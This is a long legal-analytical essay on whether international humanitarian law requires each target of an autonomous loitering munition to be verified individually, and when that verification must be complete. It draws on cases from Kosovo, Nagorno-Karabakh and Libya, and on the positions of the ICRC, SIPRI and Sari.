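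Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* suspected that the radar's operators had deliberately provoked a shot near the border and then switched off. They were speculating, as NATO was still investigating. They assumed that a HARM without a signal flies on to the end of its range, but it is supposed to continue towards the radar's last position or destroy itself, depending on whether it has locked on. Neither behaviour explains why a missile aimed at a radar near the border fell 30 or 40 miles beyond it.

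The Sofia incident was one of several. A British minister told Parliament in June 1999 that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria since the conflict began (Hansard, 1999). NATO admitted that five had come from its aircraft in error. The minister did not give their types, so it is unclear how many were HARMs.

The pilot in the Sofia case had a particular radar to attack and strong evidence that it was hostile. The house was in danger because it lay beyond the radar on the missile's path. A planner can reduce that danger by choosing the direction of attack, which is one of the precautions under Article 57(2)(a)(ii). A pilot being tracked by a missile battery has little time to do this. Lambeth reports that elsewhere in the campaign, NATO's rules against collateral damage often ruled out the best tactical attack headings.

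NATO also required human approval for attacks on radars that appeared briefly. Crews had to get clearance from the air operations centre, and Lambeth blames this requirement, along with a cumbersome chain of command, for many lost opportunities. The centre could never get political clearance to attack the most troublesome early-warning radars in Montenegro.

Supporters of class-and-area attacks can argue that waiting for approval is not feasible, because a target that transmits for 20 seconds will be gone before anyone approves the strike. Opponents can reply that NATO accepted the delay for 78 days and lost only two aircraft. That reply is weaker for a force without NATO's jammers and control of the air, because what is feasible depends on the means available.

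A loitering munition can wait near the radar, but it also needs the radar to keep transmitting. At 150 km/h, it covers only about 800 metres in 20 seconds. It speeds up in a dive, but it would still have to be close by when the radar came on. A Harpy that lost the signal would break off and resume its search. This protects whatever is near the silent radar for the moment, but the munition stays in the air and could attack the next emitter it detects.

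### Loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in 2016 and again in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh from 27 September to 10 November 2020. By then it also had two smaller Israeli munitions, the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker. Bode and Watts reproduce estimates that it had 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers.

Azerbaijan appears to have attacked radars and missile launchers first, then artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Video from October 2020 seems to show a Harop destroying a radar from an Armenian S-300 air-defence system. Analysts who catalogued the wrecked equipment from images could often identify the vehicle but not the munition that hit it. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war, and nobody has established how many were killed by loitering munitions.

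Azerbaijan reportedly dealt with the silent radars by converting old An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted aircraft and flying them towards the Armenian defences. When the batteries tracked and engaged the biplanes, Harops struck the radars.

This kind of bait makes identification more reliable, because a radar that comes on in response to a hostile aircraft and then guides a missile at it is almost certainly part of an air defence. A weather radar transmits whether or not an aircraft is approaching. Bait also lets the attacker choose the time, so the munition can search for only the few minutes when the decoy is in range and will meet far fewer other emitters than if it circled all afternoon. A crew that has decoys can use them as a precaution as well as a trick, but it would have to set the munition to accept only signals that began after the decoy arrived.

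It is less certain whether operators selected the radars. Joël Postma, whose account Bode and Watts quote, writes that the Harop detected the radar signal and dived on its source. However, the Harop's listed equipment includes no radio seeker, so other sensors may have located the radar and directed an operator to it. Bode and Watts leave open the possibility that the Harop can attack without human assessment but that its users keep a person in control. On the available evidence, operators in the war attacked individual targets with the help of automated flight and tracking, so the war offers little evidence that searching by target class works in battle.

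A sales brochure that calls a munition "fully autonomous" is poor evidence that an attacker set only a target class and an area. Elbit Systems calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and in the same sentence describes its targets as "operator-designated". Poland's WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate munition, but that mode applies to targets already selected. In both cases, the phrase seems to refer to what the munition does after a person has chosen the target.

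### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous report of an autonomous attack comes from Libya's civil war. In 2020, the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The Panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, which it called "fire, forget and find".

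The Panel did not identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 worked without an operator, or state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although news outlets presented the passage as describing the first time a machine had hunted people on its own initiative. The sentence on convoys attributes the attacks to piloted drones *or* autonomous weapons, along with other loitering munitions. The date is also unclear. Bode and Watts place the attack in March 2020, but the Panel's text dates only the announcement of the offensive, on 27 March. Its table of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date on which the Kargu-2 was identified.

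In an attack without a data connection, an operator might select a vehicle on video and lose the link during the dive, or enter coordinates for the munition to fly to, or the munition might search for a type of vehicle and pick one. Only the last is a class-and-area attack. The word "find" suggests this kind of attack, but in a 2018 promotional video the manufacturer, STM, advertised "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", which suggests the operator enters a location. The same video showed the munition identifying a parked pick-up truck before striking it.

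STM denied the report. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Before the report appeared, however, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards, it claimed autonomy only for navigation. Bode and Watts think that STM most likely changed its language and left the technology as it was. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, but it is based on two sets of marketing statements, and STM had a commercial motive for both. The Kargu-2 may well have been able to select targets in 2020, but it is unknown whether anyone in Libya used it that way.

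If someone did, verification would have been much harder than in the radar box. A supply convoy may include civilian lorries, which a software profile for vehicles would have had to distinguish from military ones. Retreating troops remain lawful targets unless they surrender, and surrender depends on what a person does in the last minutes or seconds before an attack. The Kargu-2 can fly for about 30 minutes and up to 10 km, which reduces the problem but does not solve it, because an unrestricted search could still cover up to about 314 km².

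Libya's air defences also show why attackers want weapons that do not depend on a radio signal. Haftar's side had Pantsir short-range missile systems, whose crews sometimes switched from radar to cameras to avoid Turkish jamming. The Panel reports that the Pantsirs still suffered heavy losses to a combination of drones and loitering munitions. A Harpy could not have found a Pantsir whose radar was off, but an operator with a camera could have, as could a munition that recognised the vehicle's shape, although shape has weaknesses as evidence.

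Two other loitering munitions turned up in Libya. The Panel lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, among the arms transferred to the government's side, but this does not establish that anyone launched it at a radar. A photograph from the same month shows the fuselage of a Warmate, as its maker confirmed. A Polish defence magazine guessed that the Warmate was damaged before anyone could use it. Its owner is unknown.

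### More targets, and more people in them

Loitering munitions became common in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Bode and Watts studied three wars and found that this one pointed most strongly to a growing use of these munitions in populated areas. They could not establish how often the munition, rather than its operator, chose the target. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told *Wired* in March 2022 that what makers promote as autonomy is often just steering towards a target that a human has identified. These assessments date from 2022 and 2023, so they do not cover what either army has fielded since.

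Bode and Watts catalogued 24 munitions on sale by 2023. Most let the operator call off a strike, and one maker, DefendTex, promised that its systems would never attack without human confirmation. But at least eight appeared to have some form of target recognition software, and 14 could carry a fragmentation warhead meant for use against people. UVision advertised its Hero-120 for use against "soft targets in populated urban areas". If a munition already has recognition software, its buyer may need to change only settings or policy to let it attack without the operator's confirmation.

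IAI's products show that a manufacturer can add an operator for reasons other than caution. The Harop's cameras let it attack targets that the Harpy cannot, such as silent radars, artillery and vehicles, including in towns. Its operator makes each strike easier to verify, but these targets are also harder to judge. IAI had a commercial reason for the change as well as a possible legal one, because a weapon that matches radio signals against a library could not have found the artillery that Azerbaijan went on to attack.

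Britain's Brimstone missile likewise gained a laser seeker but kept a mode that needs no laser. Article 57 governs the crew's choice between them in a given attack, because it is a choice of means and methods.

The ICRC sees a wider trend towards looser limits. It points to investment in swarms, the use of artificial intelligence in targeting, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which armed forces can use against more kinds of target and in more situations. It also counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a mine strikes whoever or whatever sets it off. By that definition, mines have the longest record of any autonomous weapon, and that record was bad enough to lead States to ban anti-personnel mines. Mines show the harm that can result when a weapon has a crude target profile and no time limit, but they differ from a loitering munition such as the Harpy. A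 pressure mine responds to weight and can remain active for years, whereas a Harpy compares a signal with a library and can fly only for hours.

### What the cases leave out

Ships have carried automatic guns such as the American Phalanx since 1980, but Sari notes that these were mainly for stopping missiles and aircraft where few civilians were present. A good safety record in those conditions is weak evidence that a munition searching for lorries near a town would be safe. The guns also usually have a human supervisor, who may have stopped errors that an unsupervised munition such as the Harpy would have carried through. Nobody counts the strikes that supervisors cancelled, so accident figures do not measure the benefit of supervision.

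The known errors are also a biased sample. An American radar crew that survives a HARM strike will report it, and the Bulgarian government will complain if a missile hits a Bulgarian house. An enemy force may hide or exaggerate its losses, and people near a destroyed radar may not know which weapon killed their neighbours or who chose the target. There is no well-documented case of a Harpy hitting a civilian radar. This could mean that such errors are rare, that the Harpy is rarely launched in its autonomous mode, or that nobody outside the armed force concerned found out.

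Wreckage can identify a munition and video can show what it hit, but neither shows whether a person chose the target. To establish that, an investigator would need the munition's settings at launch, the record of its data link and any log of what its software matched. The armed force that fired it may hold all three, or they may have been destroyed with the munition. In the cases from Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya, no armed force has published the target profile, area and search time that its crew set.

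## Must each target be verified, or is verifying the class enough?

Before launch, the crew with the radar box can check that a certain type of radar is military and that, as far as anyone knows, only the enemy operates it in the area. The crew cannot check the particular radar that the munition will strike, because nobody knows which one that will be. These checks may satisfy a duty to verify the class of target, but they are only part of what a duty to verify each target would require.

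### The case for the individual target

Sari argues that the duty applies to the specific person or object that the weapon will hit. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class but still not know whether the vehicle a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. In Sari's view, Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires the attacker to find out what that vehicle is.

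The wording of the Protocol supports him. An attacker must verify "the objectives to be attacked" and check that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking "them". The ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4)(a) also refers to "a specific military objective". The presumptions in cases of doubt protect a particular person or building. Under Article 52(2), destroying an object must bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time, and those circumstances can differ between two identical tanks. Sari cites the Dutch jurist Frits Kalshoven for the view that this test prevents commanders from relying only on abstract categories.

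Earlier drafts used similar language. The ICRC's 1958 *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* would have required anyone ordering an attack to make sure that "the objective, or objectives, to be attacked" were military and "duly identified". The ICRC's commentary on the 1973 draft required identification "in a given case". The 1958 rules are weak evidence of what States agreed, because governments hardly reacted to them and the ICRC took them no further, but many of their provisions resemble those that States adopted in 1977.

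Sari finds the same approach in three military manuals, though they do not all help him equally:

- **Denmark.** Verification extends to anything that could shed more light on the specific nature of the individual or object. This is the clearest support for his reading, because it covers objects as well as people.
- **Norway.** In a planned operation against a person, the attacker must locate "the right person". This passage says little about radars.
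- **United States.** Attackers must confirm that the person or object is in fact the intended target. But a crew that intends to destroy any radar of a given type could argue that every genuine match is an intended target.

The court judgments he relies on did not concern weapons that search for their own targets. In *Strugar* (2005), a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal considered the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The judges rejected a bare assertion that enemy forces might be inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. By the same reasoning, the possible presence of enemy radars would not justify striking whatever is in the area. But a Harpy compares each emission with its library before it attacks, and the judgment does not settle whether this comparison is enough.

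In the 2009 appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal's appeals chamber rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. It held that the distinction between civilian and military must be made case by case, for the specific incidents. An attacker therefore cannot declare a district military and treat everything in it as a target. The radar crew instead uses its area as evidence of who owns a radar of a known type, and the judgment does not forbid that inference.

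In the *Targeted Killings* case of 2006, Israel's Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking a direct part in hostilities. The ruling is relevant because Israel makes the Harpy and has not joined the Protocol. However, a civilian becomes a lawful target only through their own conduct, so an attacker has to investigate that person. The passage does not cover objects such as an air-defence radar, which is military because of what it is.

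Together, these judgments support the view that everything an attacker strikes must itself be a lawful target. They do not settle whether strong evidence about a class is enough to show that each of its members is a lawful target.

### The case for a narrow class

Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, record two readings of the phrase "a specific military objective". Their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) draws on a workshop with 27 legal experts in November 2022. Lawyers had traditionally taken the phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker had identified. The experts agreed that it is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission", but some thought it could cover a "class of objectives" or a "specific target group". On their view, a weapon programmed to attack tanks could lawfully attack any tank. Bruun,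 Bo and Goussac do not say how many experts held this view.

The United States took a related position in 2019, arguing that a commander could use an autonomous function to attack "specific targets" that were unknown when the weapon was activated. On this view, a target need only be specific by the time the weapon engages it. Bruun and colleagues explain that the United States accepts some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike, provided it stays within its target profile and a set area.

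Supporters of the class reading can point out that the commentaries do not explain how specific a "specific" objective must be. They can also cite the commentary on the 1958 draft. Sari notes that it would have planners ensure that the target "belongs to a category of objective of generally recognised military importance". This gives categories a place in verification, but planners would still have to check that the target belongs to the category, which they cannot do by studying the category alone.

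The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers them somewhat better support. As the ICRC describes it, the treaty allows certain munitions with no more than nine submunitions, if each submunition is built to find and attack "a single target object" and can destroy and deactivate itself. Such a submunition can find a vehicle that nobody has picked out, so the States that agreed to the treaty evidently did not regard every weapon that finds its own target as indiscriminate. But a treaty about which munitions to ban does not settle how an attacker must verify targets in a particular attack. Its wording also treats each submunition's target as a single object.

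Opponents in the SIPRI workshop argued that Article 51(5)(a) might rule out a weapon programmed to attack several distinct targets in the same mission. The article prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separated military objectives as one when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. The argument seems to stretch this rule, which applies only where civilians are concentrated. Also, a munition that dives on one radar does not bombard the ground between that radar and the next.

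### Which reading fits the text better?

The individual reading fits the wording better. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it passes two tests, and a "specific" military objective most naturally means a particular object. *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), a report by an International Law Association study group, defines objects narrowly, by their physical limits. In a school with several buildings, for example, only the buildings in military use can become military objectives. The report's conclusion carries weight because the group included many specialists in this law, but Sari was a member, so it is not wholly independent support for his view.

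Even if the enemy's whole air-defence system is one military objective, as a defender of the class reading could argue, the attacker still has to establish that a particular emitter belongs to it. The ICRC accepts something similar for assessing military advantage, where attackers may consider each radar's role in a wider attack on the system. That role affects how much a radar is worth as a target, but it does not show that a particular emitter is part of the system.

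Evidence about a class can nevertheless be evidence about an individual. Suppose the crew knows that every radar of a certain type in the box is a working enemy air-defence radar. If the munition strikes a radar of that type, it must have struck a military objective, even though nobody knew beforehand which one it would be. For this reasoning to work, three things must be true:

1. Every member of the class in the area is a military objective.
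2. The target profile matches only members of the class.
3. Both of these remain true until the strike.

The second condition is easy to overlook. *Target profiles*, a 2019 paper by Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, explains why. Designers usually have a "type of thing" in mind, such as a tank, but the weapon attacks whatever produces a certain pattern of sensor data. The things that produce the pattern may only partly overlap with the things people meant to attack. The paper gives the example of a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may intend it for armoured vehicles, but civilian vehicles will also match the pattern.

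Correctly judging that a type of radar is military therefore does not complete the verification. The crew also needs good grounds for believing that whatever the munition attacks will be a radar of that type and in enemy hands. The crew can gather much of that evidence before launch, but the munition compares a particular emitter with the target type only after launch. Whether the crew can meet the duty by relying on the munition for that comparison, and when verification must be complete, are separate disputes.

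### Why the type of target matters

Evidence about a class is strongest when its members are military by nature. An air-defence radar has a military function wherever it stands, so a judgement about the type is likely to hold for each working radar. According to the ICRC, the contribution such objects make to military action varies less with context. They are also usually easier to tell apart from civilian objects. For instance, a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship.

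A class judgement about tanks or radars is a strong starting point, but not enough on its own. An objective by nature can lose its military status, although Bruun and colleagues report that most experts regarded such objectives as easier for autonomous weapons to identify because their status never changes. The International Law Association group gives the example of a deserted barracks that now houses refugees. Its nature can be said to have changed, so it is no longer a military objective unless its location or intended use makes it one. Some of the group's members also thought that destroying an objective by nature arguably offers a military advantage almost automatically, but others disagreed.

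The case for verifying only the class is much weaker for objects that are military by use. A civilian truck that the army requisitions to carry troops to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way. Suppose the army is using 30 of the 40 trucks of one model in a district to carry troops. A crew could correctly conclude that most trucks of that model there are military, but a munition that recognises the model cannot distinguish them from the ten that civilians still drive. It also could not detect when the army had returned the others to their owners. The crew could narrow the class to trucks in a convoy that a drone has just watched loading troops, but by then someone has identified the convoy itself.

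Objects that are military by purpose, meaning their intended future use, raise the same problem before that use begins. During the Falklands war of 1982, a British order allowed the government to requisition merchant ships, and some of them carried troops and equipment to the islands. Those ships were military objectives while they did so. The International Law Association group argued that a general power to requisition ships would not have made the rest of the merchant fleet military objectives by purpose, since an attacker would first have had to determine which ships the government was going to take. The group therefore required information about "a specific object (and not a class of objects)". It was writing about future use, but its reason, that each object must individually meet the definition of a military objective, applies to every kind of target.

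A place can also be a military objective because of its location, such as a hill that an army needs to hold. Several Western States have declared that this can apply to a specific area of land. The radar crew could not treat its search box as a single target under this rule, because the box matters only for the radars that may be in it. The study group distinguished an area that is itself a military objective from one that contains several.

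### Limiting autonomous weapons to objectives by nature

The ICRC proposes a new treaty that would allow autonomous weapon systems to target only objects that are military by nature, such as weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. The treaty would also ban the use of these systems against people. The ICRC argues that the restriction on objects reflects how armed forces already use most of these systems, and that States should agree on it before they develop systems for other targets.

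The proposal depends on keeping the category of objects that are military by nature narrow. A 2009 Harvard University manual on air and missile warfare suggested that some objects become military by nature only in certain circumstances, and listed factories, railways, bridges and oil depots among the candidates. If States accepted that, an autonomous weapon could target bridges and still comply with the ICRC's limit. The ICRC objected to this, and the International Law Association group unanimously found no legal basis for it. The group would treat such objects as military by use.

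Even with a narrow definition, the limit would not by itself protect a purely civilian radar. It governs which targets people may choose, but a munition may still strike a weather radar whose signal falls within the library's tolerance. The ICRC applies the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to such cases. In its example, activating a weapon set to attack a type of troop carrier would be indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike. By the same reasoning, the crew could not lawfully launch the munition if they knew the box contained a weather radar whose signal might match the library. The crew would have to move the box, tighten the match or use another weapon.

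A harder case is a long-range radar that guides airliners and also sends its data to the enemy's air-defence command. It becomes a military objective by use, rather than by nature, if those data contribute effectively to military action and destroying the radar would offer a definite advantage. The International Law Association group reports the prevailing view that the whole object then becomes a lawful target, even if less than half of its use is military. The group thought attackers should still count the loss of the civilian service as incidental harm, though it acknowledged the opposite view.

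A Harpy could not detect the data link, because the radar transmits the same pulses with or without it. Someone would have to investigate that site and keep the information up to date. The ICRC's limit would bar autonomous weapons from targeting such a radar, but attackers could still strike it with a weapon directed at that particular site, subject to the other rules. This division seems sensible, because the decision depends on facts that no radio seeker can observe.

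A military radar can also pass into civilian use. If an army gave an old surveillance radar to a civilian airport, the radar might keep transmitting the signals listed in the munition's library. By analogy with the barracks that houses refugees, it would probably no longer be military by nature. This risk is lower for missile-guidance radars, because an airport has no use for them. A crew could therefore make its class judgement more reliable by including only missile-guidance radars in the library, although the munition would then not attack the surveillance radars that warn the enemy's batteries.

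Abandoned equipment is mainly a problem for weapons that recognise shapes, since a radar that nobody is operating normally transmits nothing. Destroying a tank whose crew ran out of fuel and walked away may still offer a definite advantage if the enemy could recover it. Destroying a burnt-out tank offers none, so it is legally a civilian object under the Protocol, which treats every object that is not a military objective as civilian.

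If the attacker's own troops have captured a tank, the main danger is friendly fire, which the attacker can reduce by tracking those troops' positions better. Civilians are at greater risk when captured equipment is no longer in military use. A tank that a town displays as a war memorial has the outline of a military objective and stands where people gather. Under the ICRC's limit, a crew could still load the profile for that type of tank, so the crew would need to know about the memorial and keep the search area away from it.

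## When must verification be complete?

A crew that finds a tank memorial on a map before launch can rely on that check for the whole flight, because the memorial will still be there when the munition arrives. Other information goes out of date much sooner. Suppose the crew with the radar box receives its intelligence at 06:00 and launches at 08:00. The munition reaches the box at 08:30 and begins to search. At 09:00 a civilian convoy drives into the box and stops at the roadside. At 09:59 a radar near the convoy starts transmitting, and at 10:00 the munition strikes the radar.

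The crew's intelligence was two hours old at launch and four hours old at the strike, and it did not include the convoy. The radar is still a military objective with lorries parked beside it, but the explosion would now endanger civilians. If the munition recognised vehicles by shape, the convoy would also undermine the verification, because the software might mistake a lorry for its target.

### When does the attack begin?

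Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines attacks but does not specify when one starts. This hardly matters for a rifle, because the bullet arrives almost as soon as the soldier fires. It matters more for the radar box, where two hours pass between the last human act and the explosion.

Bruun and colleagues put the earliest arguable start at the point when an activated weapon begins comparing sensor data with its target profile, and the latest at the point when it applies force. The ICRC dates the attack from activation itself. An earlier SIPRI study, which Sari cites, also considers the moments when the weapon identifies a potential target and when it selects one. In the example, these views give different results:

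| When the attack begins | Time | When the convoy arrives | What this implies for the duty to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 08:00 | During the attack | The crew must assess every strike the munition could make before it launches |
| Start of the search | 08:30 | During the attack | The crew has another half-hour to update its information, if it can still reach the munition |
| Detection or selection of the radar | 09:59 | Before the attack | The information should be current at 09:59 |
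| Release of force | 10:00 | Before the attack | The information should be current at the strike itself |

A later start gives the crew more time to finish its checks, but it also requires the crew to account for what happens in that time. If the attack begins at 08:00, the crew can defend its verification by what it knew and could foresee at launch. If it begins at 09:59, the crew has to explain why it did not know that the convoy had already been in the box for an hour.

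Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a single attack. The United States told the Geneva expert group in 2019 that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. Some experts at SIPRI's 2022 workshop argued that "every shot is an attack". Each new attack requires a new legal assessment, so a crew that launches six munitions into the box might have to make one assessment or six.

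Both positions cause difficulties if taken to the extreme. If a whole campaign against air defences were one attack, an assessment on the first morning might cover weeks of strikes. The campaign group Article 36 has warned that an attack must have some boundaries for the law to keep its structure. But if each shot required a fresh assessment when it was fired, nobody could make one for a munition that was out of contact. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, whom Sari cites, observes that this narrow reading essentially rules out autonomous weapons.

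### The case for activation

The ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins at activation. It argues that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Once an autonomous weapon system is active, it selects and strikes targets without them, so they can make that judgement only beforehand. If the attack begins at activation, the legal assessment and the start of the attack happen at the same moment.

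The crew must therefore consider every strike the munition could make, anywhere in the box and at any time during the search, whatever the trigger. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. If the authorities had announced an evacuation along the road for 09:00, for example, the crew would have to plan for the convoy. The ICRC thinks such an assessment is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

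The argument about timing is not conclusive. Planners routinely verify targets before an attack begins, and Article 57 applies to planners as well as to those who decide to attack. The law could therefore require people to finish their assessment before they activate the weapon, even if the attack starts later.

### The case for a later point

Sari argues that the duty to verify continues after activation, because it concerns the individual object that the weapon will strike, and at 08:00 no such object has been selected. The crew can decide that a type of radar is a military objective, but it cannot confirm that the munition will strike the object it checked. In Sari's view, that part of the duty continues until the munition matches a particular emission.

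Sari finds a similar sequence in NATO's targeting procedure. Headquarters may validate a target from an intelligence file days or weeks before a strike. Immediately before the strike, someone must still identify the actual person or object, with reasonable certainty, as a valid military objective. Sari thinks this final identification completes verification, and in the radar box only the munition is there to make it.

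The ICRC can best answer that the crew need not know which radar the munition will hit, provided that every object that could trigger a strike is a lawful target. A duty to verify that continues after launch also protects nobody if no person can carry it out. Sari would let the munition complete the verification under certain conditions, but the ICRC maintains that people cannot hand over legal determinations to machines.

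Sari's best answer is that an assessment of every possible strike is a forecast. Verifying something means testing it against evidence, and a careful forecast made at 08:00 may be wrong by 10:00. According to the ICRC's own paper, which partly supports him, commanders should collect and analyse information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

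The ICRC can reply that it requires both a full assessment at activation and continued attention afterwards. If so, the two sides agree on most of what a crew with a data link must do and differ mainly over a crew that can do nothing after launch. The ICRC considers that launch lawful only if the advance assessment covers every possible strike, while Sari also considers whether the munition can perform the remaining checks well enough.

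Sari's account fits the wording of the duty better, since the "objectives to be attacked" are individual things. The ICRC's account gives more practical guidance to a crew without a link, because it focuses on the period when the crew can still change something.

### How far the comparison with mines goes

The ICRC also relies on a comparison with mines. Under Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps, a person laying a mine must already follow several rules that usually govern attacks, including the ban on indiscriminate use and the duty to warn civilians. That person does not know who will set off the mine or when. If the law can apply to their conduct when they lay the mine, it can presumably apply to the radar crew's conduct at launch.

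Mine law also shows that duties can continue after that point. Amended Protocol II provides for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines remain active. A 1907 convention on naval mines already required certain mines to become harmless when their user lost control of them.

But the 1996 treaty does not prove that emplacement is an attack under Additional Protocol I. States may have written special rules for emplacement because the general rules did not clearly cover it. Diego Mauri, whom Sari also cites, draws the opposite conclusion from the commentary on mine-laying. He argues that an attack occurs when a weapon system releases force against a selected target.

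The comparison with land mines is weakest for a weapon that searches. A land mine stays in place, so the people who laid it know where it will explode and can inspect, fence and guard that spot. The radar crew knows only that the strike will fall somewhere in its box. If the box measures 10 km by 10 km, the crew would have to monitor all 100 km² to give civilians similar protection.

Sari contrasts the Harpy's signal library with a mine's passive trigger. The library makes a launch easier to justify than laying a mine, because the munition can ignore a radar that does not match. But it also moves an important part of identification to after launch, a step that rules focused on emplacement barely address.

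### Keeping the information current

Military manuals do not treat verification as finished once a target has been approved. Sari cites three that require further checks:

- **United Kingdom.** Commanders must constantly review target lists in the light of new information. The manual's example is an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation using it deploys elsewhere.
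- **Denmark.** Putting a person or object on an approved list does not complete the duty. The intelligence must be sufficiently current, and the attacker must keep reassessing it until the attack.
- **Norway.** The manual takes the same position on approved lists. For attacks on people, it also requires the attacker to identify a person again after losing sight of them.

According to the commentary on the 1973 draft of the Protocol, people who launch an attack needed duties separate from those of the planners because earlier observations might be partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly since the planning stage.

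The 06:00 intelligence is therefore not enough for the radar crew if newer intelligence is available at launch. If a drone flew over the box at 07:45, the crew should look at its images before launching. None of the three manuals, as Sari describes them, sets a maximum age for intelligence. The earlier SIPRI study left open how long an advance assessment stays valid and whether someone must keep it current after activation.

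The facts the crew relies on change at different speeds, so a single time limit for verifying them would make little sense. A missile-guidance radar will probably remain military for as long as the enemy uses it. The enemy may remain the only operator of that type in the area for days, but a road that is empty at 07:45 may be full by 08:00. The crew should therefore check for civilians as close to launch as possible.

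Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, treat the order to send the weapon into battle as the decisive moment for human judgement, but they also take into account the time that passes afterwards. The longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. For example, a weapon may be programmed with information about people's daily routines, which may have changed by the time it strikes.

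On this approach, a commander who wants to justify a two-hour search needs reason to think that information that was good at launch would remain good enough for two hours. Schmitt and Thurnher add that if a commander expects jamming, or sends the weapon underwater, the launch will probably be the last chance to exercise judgement. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol similarly calls for "even greater caution" when an attacker cannot see the objective because of distance or darkness.

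A data link could let the crew delay that last chance. Suppose the munition flew to the edge of the box but could not attack until the crew sent a further command. Under the ICRC's definition, activation would then occur at that command rather than at launch. If the crew waited until 09:15 and checked the box again first, it could discover the convoy before the munition was free to strike.

### Cancelling an attack after losing contact

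Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once a problem with the target, or excessive civilian harm, "becomes apparent". Its British drafters meant this duty to bind every commander able to stop the attack. If a drone operator sees the convoy at 09:05 and the data link works, the people controlling the munition have to act on the report, even if they don't know which radar the munition will strike. If a strike where the convoy is would cause excessive harm, they should suspend the search unless they can keep the munition away from the convoy.

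Suppose instead that the link fails at 08:45. Under the Protocol, the attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", without the qualifier "feasible". The customary rule, as the ICRC states it, requires attackers to do everything feasible to stop the attack. It would be unreasonable to read either version as requiring the impossible, such as recalling a shell after it has been fired.

Even after the crew loses contact, the duty still binds anyone who has the authority and the means to prevent the harm. Headquarters, for example, may be able to reach the munition through a relay aircraft, warn the convoy or hold back further launches.

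If nobody sees the convoy, the danger never "becomes apparent", but the attacker still has a continuing duty to gather information and so cannot escape the duty of precaution by not looking. If a drone was available to watch the box and the crew had no good reason to leave it on the ground, the failure to look could itself be a breach.

### Can the munition cancel the attack itself?

States disagree about whether a person must be able to intervene. Bruun and colleagues report that several States read the duty to take precautions as requiring human involvement while force is being applied, largely because of the rule on cancellation. Germany argues instead that people need not exercise physical control at all times if they have sufficient assurance that the weapon will act foreseeably and lawfully, and that a weapon may deactivate itself if necessary.

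An automatic abort can help only with changes the weapon can detect. In the example, the radar is still transmitting at 10:00, so an abort like the Harpy's, which depends on the signal stopping, would not protect the convoy. The ICRC says more generally that technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

A better-equipped munition could have what Schmitt and Thurnher call "shut-down criteria", which would make it disengage or ask an operator for guidance. Sari considers programming a weapon to disengage as soon as it detects a risk to civilians, but notes that this would severely limit its military usefulness. The weapon would also need a sensor that could detect civilians.

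Self-destruction works differently because it usually depends on time or distance. A timer set for 09:30 would have saved the convoy in the example, while one set for 10:30 would not, but the munition would not have responded to the lorries in either case. A timer shortens the period the crew's advance assessment has to cover, but it cannot replace a decision to cancel when circumstances change.

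The ICRC nevertheless considers self-destruction or self-neutralisation essential for autonomous weapons whose users cannot monitor and deactivate them. It also wants a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose it was launched for.

### Is it unlawful to launch without a recall link?

Experts at the SIPRI workshop disagreed on this too. Some argued that States developing autonomous weapons must preserve the user's ability to cancel an attack. Others regarded such safeguards as characteristics a commander should consider when choosing between weapons. On the second view, a munition that cannot be recalled may still be lawful in limited circumstances.

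The second view fits Article 57 better, because most of the article's precautions concern particular attacks and it does not prescribe equipment. This view still leaves the crew responsible for its choice of weapon. According to the ICRC, attackers cannot use an autonomous weapon as an excuse for omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. The rules may therefore require an attacker to use a munition that allows intervention if one is available.

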